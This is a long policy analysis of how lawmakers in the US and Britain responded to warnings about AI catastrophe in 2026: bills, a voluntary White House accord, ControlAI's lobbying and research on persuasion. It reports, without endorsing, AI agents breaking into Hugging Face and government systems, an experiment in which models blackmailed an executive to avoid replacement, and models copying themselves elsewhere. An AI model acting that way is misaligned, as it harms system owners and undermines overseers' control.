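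Most of the members who spoke up in public were Democrats. They may have been waiting until enough people on their own side had spoken, as in the earlier example of ten legislators with different thresholds. With an election approaching, they also had a simpler reason to speak. Republicans controlled the government, so Democrats could accuse them of ignoring a danger without having to write a law themselves.

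### Four days before the election

When Coxon posted, the House had four working days left before a six-week break for the campaign. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He suggested that Congress meet with AI executives instead.

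The lack of time constrained backbenchers, but not the leaders who set the calendar. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and a month before an election. In those weeks, unlike in 2026, a steep fall in share prices showed everyone the damage from waiting. The Treasury also sent Congress a draft bill within a week, whereas in September 2026 the administration had no such bill to offer and the president didn't want one.

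Democrats couldn't schedule a vote, but many also seemed content to wait. Rep. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress", and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing for four years. Democrats controlled the Senate for two of those years. Rep. Greg Landsman of Ohio called the problem "so straightforward", because even the industry wanted rules.

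He was partly right about the industry. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". But that phrase could describe almost any AI safety bill, and Democrats were divided between banning superintelligence and much narrower requirements for safety reviews. Without agreement on a text, officials could support action in general but had no specific bill to vote for.

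Some critics thought Congress was right not to hurry. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy and that existing laws are enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the industry to slow down and suggesting that the biggest companies should be free to coordinate on it. To Wimbish and Dayen, this looked like the beginnings of a cartel among companies that were spending money rapidly. That is a fair worry about the companies' own proposals, but a weaker objection to a law requiring testing, which companies could obey without making a deal with each other.

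### The split in the White House

Trump's advisers were already divided before Coxon's post (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work on possible guardrails (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, feared that regulation would slow development or reduce competition (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

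In public, Trump dismissed the warnings. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He also called the warnings of extinction a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

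People in the administration were arguing for guardrails in private while the president threatened anybody who leaked, which is close to what we would expect if officials were worried but silent. But officials can want guardrails without fearing extinction. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), a second-hand account of a New York Times report, describes a private debate about whether AI could destabilise the economy. There is also no sign that Trump was hiding a fear of his own. Advisers who wanted oversight had to persuade him, and they would probably have lost the chance if they had spoken publicly.

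The public warnings were followed by an agreement, but not a law. On 29 September, two weeks after the "conspiracy" post, Trump and the heads of six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's mention of future "laws or regulations" as vague. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

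The timing suggests that Trump agreed with the midterms in mind. They were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The summer's break-ins shaped the pact's terms. The companies promised that their systems would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fits what had happened at Hugging Face much better than it fits Coxon's warning.

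In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael became a vice chair. The group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. One of its aims was to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months, has since left her post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap she left. The administration's advocates of oversight therefore lost one of their most powerful members soon after their first success.

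The accord included no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
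| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are more specific than anything the federal government had obtained that spring. California dropped a similar requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in 2025 to get the bill passed. But the promises are still voluntary. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because it sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies also seem to be writing the minimum standards themselves.

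Scott Kupor, another vice chair, gave Curi the administration's case for this approach. He thinks rigid laws would soon be obsolete. He and other officials also believe that audits and reports to company boards would have serious consequences under securities law, perhaps as serious as those of government oversight. A board that hid a damning audit from investors could indeed face lawsuits. But securities law mostly punishes companies for misleading investors, not for endangering the public. Anthropic had already warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that honestly discloses such a risk may have met its duty to shareholders and can keep taking that risk.

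### The bills after the midterms

Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In the magazine's view, the definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. Sanders wanted to make the ban an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

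The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. He may have concluded that the full ban couldn't pass, or he may think recursive self-improvement is the most urgent thing to ban. A narrower bill would be easier for a nervous colleague to support, though someone would still have to define which kinds of automated research it covered.

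Ted Lieu's bill is more modest. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Lieu said that without this ability, people might as well "go to some island in the South Pacific" and await the apocalypse. After the summer of 2026, he had an answer to his question from two years earlier about what specific harm a law was meant to stop.

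Moran sounded very different that week, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for deliberate, prudent policymaking. A bill that both men can support has a better chance of passing than most, but it also does less. A switch would help with an agent that misbehaves on its developer's computers, but it might not help with a model that has copied itself elsewhere or one that anybody can download. The bill appears to have gone no further than the Sanders–Casar ban. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

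The third idea was a select committee, a temporary panel that would handle AI policy in one place. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one after Coxon's post. Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster of Illinois had been pressing for a House version with the power to subpoena witnesses. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. But some Democrats privately resented it because it might take work away from committees they already sat on, an objection that even members terrified of superintelligence could share.

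Democrats won both chambers in November and nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker. Jeffries had told members in September to "act urgently" and was reportedly open to a select committee, but he doesn't seem to have announced a decision by early December. Late in the year, the think tank Center for American Progress was still arguing for a joint House and Senate panel in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

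A member of Jeffries's staff had built an AI program to track colleagues' posts and suggest lines for him. After Coxon's resignation, it recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic had donated to Democrats, according to *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). Jeffries's office said he hadn't known about the program and never used its material, so its advice can't show why he acted as he did. But if a program that had processed more than 100,000 political posts recommended hearings and distance from Coxon, an ambitious human adviser could easily have done the same.

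Other subjects were already competing for the new majority's attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members of Congress have announced. On 24 November, its five newest entries were all about Nvidia, whose compliance with chip export limits had become a scandal. House Republicans, in their last weeks in charge, scheduled a hearing on how AI was "improving American lives" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

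### Was silence the obstacle?

Coxon's post seems to have had its own effect on what officials said. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but the rush of statements came in September. Members of Congress were also on recess in the days after the post and spoke up anyway, mostly online, so the recess doesn't explain the delay. They were silent in August partly because they were waiting for more information or for someone else to speak out first, and Coxon's resignation gave them both.

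The effect on policy is harder to find.

| What changed by December | Likeliest cause | What it suggests about the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of members called for action | Coxon's post, after the break-ins and before an election | Some members had needed others to speak first, or new information |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune began talks | Coxon's post, according to people who knew about the talks | Powerful senators could act, but had no agreed text ready |
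| Six companies promised audits and controls | The break-ins and the election | The president would accept promises but resisted rules |
| None of the main federal bills became law | Johnson, Trump, and divisions among supporters | The people who controlled the process weren't persuaded |

In this period, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. They take effect in stages up to January 2029. But the legislature finished its work for the year at the end of August, a week before Coxon posted, so its members can't have been responding to him.

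Johnson and Trump had the most power to advance or block a federal law, and neither gave any sign of privately fearing an AI catastrophe. Both said publicly that regulation would give China the lead. More candour from Democrats who feared one could overcome that opposition only by helping to defeat Republicans at the polls.

Officials' earlier silence may partly explain why Congress was unprepared in 2026. If worried officials had spoken up in 2023, they might have spent three years arguing over definitions and found out which colleagues agreed with them. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune would then have had a text to introduce in September instead of having to write one. But silence doesn't explain everything, because several bills did exist. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory testing for loss of control, and no leader gave their bill a vote.

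Four working days were also too few to judge fairly whether officials would act. From 3 January Democrats will decide what both chambers vote on and which executives must testify, though Trump will keep his veto. Jeffries will then no longer be able to blame Johnson if he leaves Lieu's bill in committee.

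## What gets a worried official to act?

Suppose an adviser gets half an hour with a member of Congress who in September called for urgent action on AI. She thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but the bill she wants him to support would only require companies to report accidents. She has to decide how much of her fear to mention. Professional advisers disagree about how much to say, and both sides draw their lessons from the same defeat.

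### Blunt warnings or modest requests

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks advisers should say what they believe. He argues that people are good at reading social cues, so if an adviser mentions extinction as if it were an embarrassing topic, the official will learn to see it that way. If the adviser treats it as an obvious and serious threat, the official is more likely to do the same.

Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also think that softened arguments sound wrong. An adviser who privately considers bioterrorism a side issue will struggle to explain why it matters most, and the official may decide that the adviser is confused or hiding something. An official who does believe the adviser will work on the wrong problem, because a rule against deepfakes does nothing about a race to superintelligence. And if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, the adviser has no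 time to start with familiar worries and raise it later.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of the message, not its tone. An adviser can politely tell a senator that he is free to disagree with her. A reader who disagreed with much of Soares's essay supported him on this point, but added that the plain message doesn't have to be that everyone will die. An adviser could say that the risk is real and society should do more about it, if that is what she thinks.

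The argument for a softer approach is that an official must later defend the measure to colleagues, some of whom think that predictions of extinction discredit whoever makes them. A legislator who doubts that AI will kill anyone can still vote to require accident reports because he worries about fraud. A modest bill can therefore attract people who disagree about the danger, which gives it a better chance of getting past each committee chair and party leader. Legislators can strengthen it later, and the adviser keeps her access in the meantime.

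Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who mostly favours candour, accepts part of this. He thinks an adviser can sometimes leave out the worst risks at a first meeting, if her recommendation makes sense without them. But he warns that when such a recommendation becomes inconvenient, nobody in the ministry can defend it, because nobody there knows what it was for.

Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. Soares and a friend who helped draft it drew opposite lessons from its defeat. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with strong enforcement. They didn't, and the bill still failed. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, that a milder version might have passed, and that Soares's advice would have made things worse.

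Soares concluded that the mild message had failed, because Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance still talked about AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary industry. He didn't blame them, because asking for annual reports doesn't suggest that you expect everyone to die.

Both theories predicted that this bill would fail, so its failure doesn't show which is right, as Soares admits. His evidence about Cruz and Vance is also weak on the veto, since neither had any say over a California bill. A proper test would compare how a blunter bill and a milder one fared in the same legislature in the same year.

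A year later, California passed a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. That supports Soares's friend, though by then Newsom also had a report from experts he had chosen himself. Soares could agree that weak laws pass more easily but reply that they won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a much blunter bill in Congress. It would ban superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill was unlikely to pass, but Cappelletti notes that the same Congress had also struggled to agree on milder rules.

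The two sides are partly arguing about different things. An adviser separately chooses how to describe the danger and how much to ask for. SB 1047 was cautious in both respects, so it offers little evidence about what happens when an adviser describes the danger bluntly but asks for something small.

### Advisers who hold back

Segerie says that almost every think tank whose staff talk freely to him about existential risk obscures the subject in public, and he includes his own, CeSIA. It removed the page about risks from its website after somebody advised that doing so would look more institutional, and he now considers the removal a mistake.

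Segerie's best example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", things that AI developers must never do. The submission referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but didn't name one, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that senior officials who disagreed about a particular risk would stop reading. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign, pressed the group to name the risks, and finally sent a separate submission that named them. He calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet.

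Segerie searched the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% discussed existential risk. A reader pointed out that about 7% raised something like loss of control. Segerie then rechecked the submissions flagged for AI pursuing its own goals and found that only around ten discussed extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. More than 200 submissions called for red lines.

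Segerie reads the low count as self-censorship, but it could just as well mean that most of these organisations don't expect AI to kill everyone. He matched exact phrases, so he may have missed submissions that made the point in other words. The joint submission is better evidence because he knew some of the people involved and what they said in private. However, it is a single case, and he took part in the argument.

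Whatever the reason, a UN official who read all 1,534 documents would conclude that hardly any serious organisation fears extinction, and would feel more eccentric for fearing it herself.

### From a briefing to a bill

ControlAI has tested blunt talk on more legislators than anyone else, mostly through cold emails followed by briefings. Gabriel Alfour says that by early 2026 it had briefed just over 150 British lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign.

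Some of the 112 lawmakers signed without a briefing, so dividing those figures, which gives three in four, overstates how often a briefing leads to a signature. Of the lawmakers who had a meeting and weren't already supporters, 48.5% signed, according to the assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. If each meeting was with a different lawmaker, then at the 48.5% rate about 78 of the signatures came from briefings and about 47 arrived by email or before the meeting began.

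That rate is well above the one in three that Leticia García Martínez reported in May 2025, after the first 70 or so briefings. If nobody else from that first group signed later, about 61% of the next 90 lawmakers must have signed to bring the average up to 48.5%. Some of the first group probably did sign later, which would make the real improvement smaller. García Martínez may also have become better at briefing.

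Later lawmakers may have signed because they could see colleagues' names on the list, which would be evidence that some officials wait for others to go first. ControlAI could check this by comparing the dates of signatures with the length of the list at each briefing. However, AI was also in the news more by 2026, which could explain some of the later signatures.

A signature doesn't show that a lawmaker has made AI a priority. One critic of Alfour's essay picked five MPs from the list and searched for what they had said about AI. He found a speech on superintelligence by one of them, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. For the other four, he found nothing or only remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but nobody seems to have published a larger one.

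Some signatories have gone further. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on banning superintelligence, because no state has an interest in a technology that "no one can control" (Browne (2026) published it under his own name). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, led a push to have AI formally recognised as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

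The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. A minister must reply to a Lords debate, but the debate does not commit the government to anything. ControlAI had one member of staff in Canada. Its briefings there led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, according to Andrea (2026), who testified at them for the group. Several other witnesses also came from organisations that campaign on extinction risk.

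In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, which ControlAI had helped draft, to the government's cybersecurity bill. The amendment, printed in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to human life, critical infrastructure or national security. It would also have required data centre operators to rehearse for such an order and the government to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* said the amendment could provide the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

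MPs debated the amendment on 16 June alongside many others. Only three went to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and MPs rejected one of those, on digital sovereignty, by 255 to 77. Sobel's clause evidently didn't get into the bill, since ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar kill switch in the Lords.

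On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had also drawn up. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from backbenchers like him very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. A serving minister would have had to resign to sign the letter.

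Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security. When Lord Goldsmith, one of the letter's signatories, asked about international rules, a minister replied that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In the reply, published on the UK Parliament's website, the minister acknowledged "serious risks" but offered no new law.

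The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. It may have influenced his 30 November warning about AI (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026) and his plan to seek an agreement on AI at the G20. But Britain was taking over the presidency anyway, and AI agents had broken into government systems that summer, so he might have done both without the letter. He also hasn't committed to a ban.

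By early December, nothing that ControlAI had drafted was law.

### What the signatures can and can't buy

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI was gaining them at about 94 a year with roughly three staff doing the briefings, on a subject few lawmakers knew anything about. The comparison comes from people who collaborate with ControlAI and recommend funding it, and the campaigns asked for very different things.

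Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for binding climate targets in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support, which involves almost no effort or political risk. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. As of May 2026, fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement. MPs may find that statement harder to sign than the climate motion, but a government can ignore 50 MPs much more easily than 412.

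ControlAI also has little contact with the people who decide which bills the government introduces. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, and everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. But a meeting isn't proof of influence, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says the group had already presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office. The government therefore knew exactly what ControlAI wanted and chose not to do it.

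### How much can a conversation change?

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether conversation changes political opinions. Canvassers talked to American voters for about ten minutes about subjects such as unauthorised immigrants, listened without judging, and exchanged personal stories. The voters' attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move somebody in the exact middle of public opinion past about 3% of other people. The shift was still present four months later. In one of the experiments, canvassers who offered only arguments had no detectable effect.

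Ordinary campaigning does even less to change votes. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for was zero.

Segerie concludes that one meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. He wants officials to hear the same warning several times from people who don't work together. His approach is plausible, since he says he often ignores a problem until a second, independent person raises it. But the canvassing experiments don't show that repetition works, because they measured the effect of a single conversation. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some officials to one briefing and others to four.

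Officials may also respond differently to a briefing than voters do to canvassers at the door. Most voters already have views about immigration, while many lawmakers have never thought about superintelligence, so a briefing has fewer existing views to overcome. The same is true for the next lobbyist they meet. An official can also act on a small change of mind, such as by asking a question in Parliament, whereas a voter may have to wait years for an election.

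The results are also measured differently. Broockman and Kalla surveyed voters later, without telling them the survey was connected to the visit, so that politeness wouldn't affect the answers. ControlAI asks for a signature from someone who has just spent 45 minutes with its staff. A lawmaker whose opinion moved by 0.08 standard deviations could sign if the statement was easy to agree with. To compare the two, an independent pollster would have to ask briefed and unbriefed lawmakers about AI six months after the briefings.

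### Constituents, demonstrations and crises

ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages, according to Andrea. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails in Britain produced only five to ten signatures. Each signature therefore took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two briefings. But emails cost the campaign very little, and some may have made a lawmaker readier to accept a meeting.

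Constituents can have more effect when there is a bill to vote on. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to call randomly selected Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. They found that the calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. No industry was spending millions to defeat that bill, so calls about AI might achieve less.

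Some advisers show officials evidence of AI misbehaving instead of describing it. In all his presentations, Segerie uses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's email, and some of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. He thinks it is the best demonstration that advanced models could have dangerous goals. Lake's speech on superintelligence also relied heavily on experiments by the AI testing group Apollo Research.

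Officials may accept only the danger they can already see. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Segerie found that ministers' staff took cyberattacks more seriously, but not other AI risks. Some asked him whether it was all hype. He once showed someone a video of a robot that had amazed him, and the person complained that it was slow and clunky.

Segerie doubts that a real disaster would be certain to move officials where a demonstration had failed. Segerie cites the activist Holly Elmore, who sets three conditions for a disaster to prompt action. People must already believe that an event of this kind would show AI to be dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and there must be an obvious next step. Events in the summer of 2026 met the first two conditions reasonably well, because anybody can see what is wrong with an AI agent breaking into somebody else's computers. They didn't meet the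 third in Congress, where supporters of action hadn't agreed on a text.

Britain came closer, because in October ministers could add powers over foreign AI models to the cybersecurity bill. Sobel had proposed using the same bill seven months earlier, but ministers showed no interest then. Their version differs a good deal from his, so he may not have influenced it. Still, the episode suggests that campaigners should have amendments ready for bills that are likely to pass, including bills about something else.

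### How far each method has got

Six steps lead from hearing the argument to enforcing a measure. The table shows the furthest step that each method has plausibly helped officials reach.

| Method | Furthest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt briefings | Sponsoring a measure, but mostly public statements | About half of briefed lawmakers sign; Sobel and a few others have proposed measures |
| Emails from constituents | A public statement | Five to ten signatures from more than 10,000 emails |
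| Demonstrations | Acceptance | Advisers' own accounts |
| Repeated contact | Unknown | No experiment on officials |
| Modest requests | A law | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York |
| A crisis | Public statements, and a measure where a bill was available | Congress in September 2026; Britain's cybersecurity amendment |

Modest requests have been the most successful, but partly because the California and New York laws require less. None of these methods has produced an enforced legal limit on how dangerous a model a company may build.

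There is also no good evidence that any of them has changed how officials rank the risk of catastrophe against their other concerns. Sobel is the most likely exception, since he put forward an amendment on it and used one of a backbencher's few chances to introduce a bill. ControlAI could look for others by counting the questions its signatories asked, the speeches they gave, and the amendments they put their names to in the year before they signed and the year after. Those records are public, and they would show some sign of it if a lawmaker had really changed her priorities.
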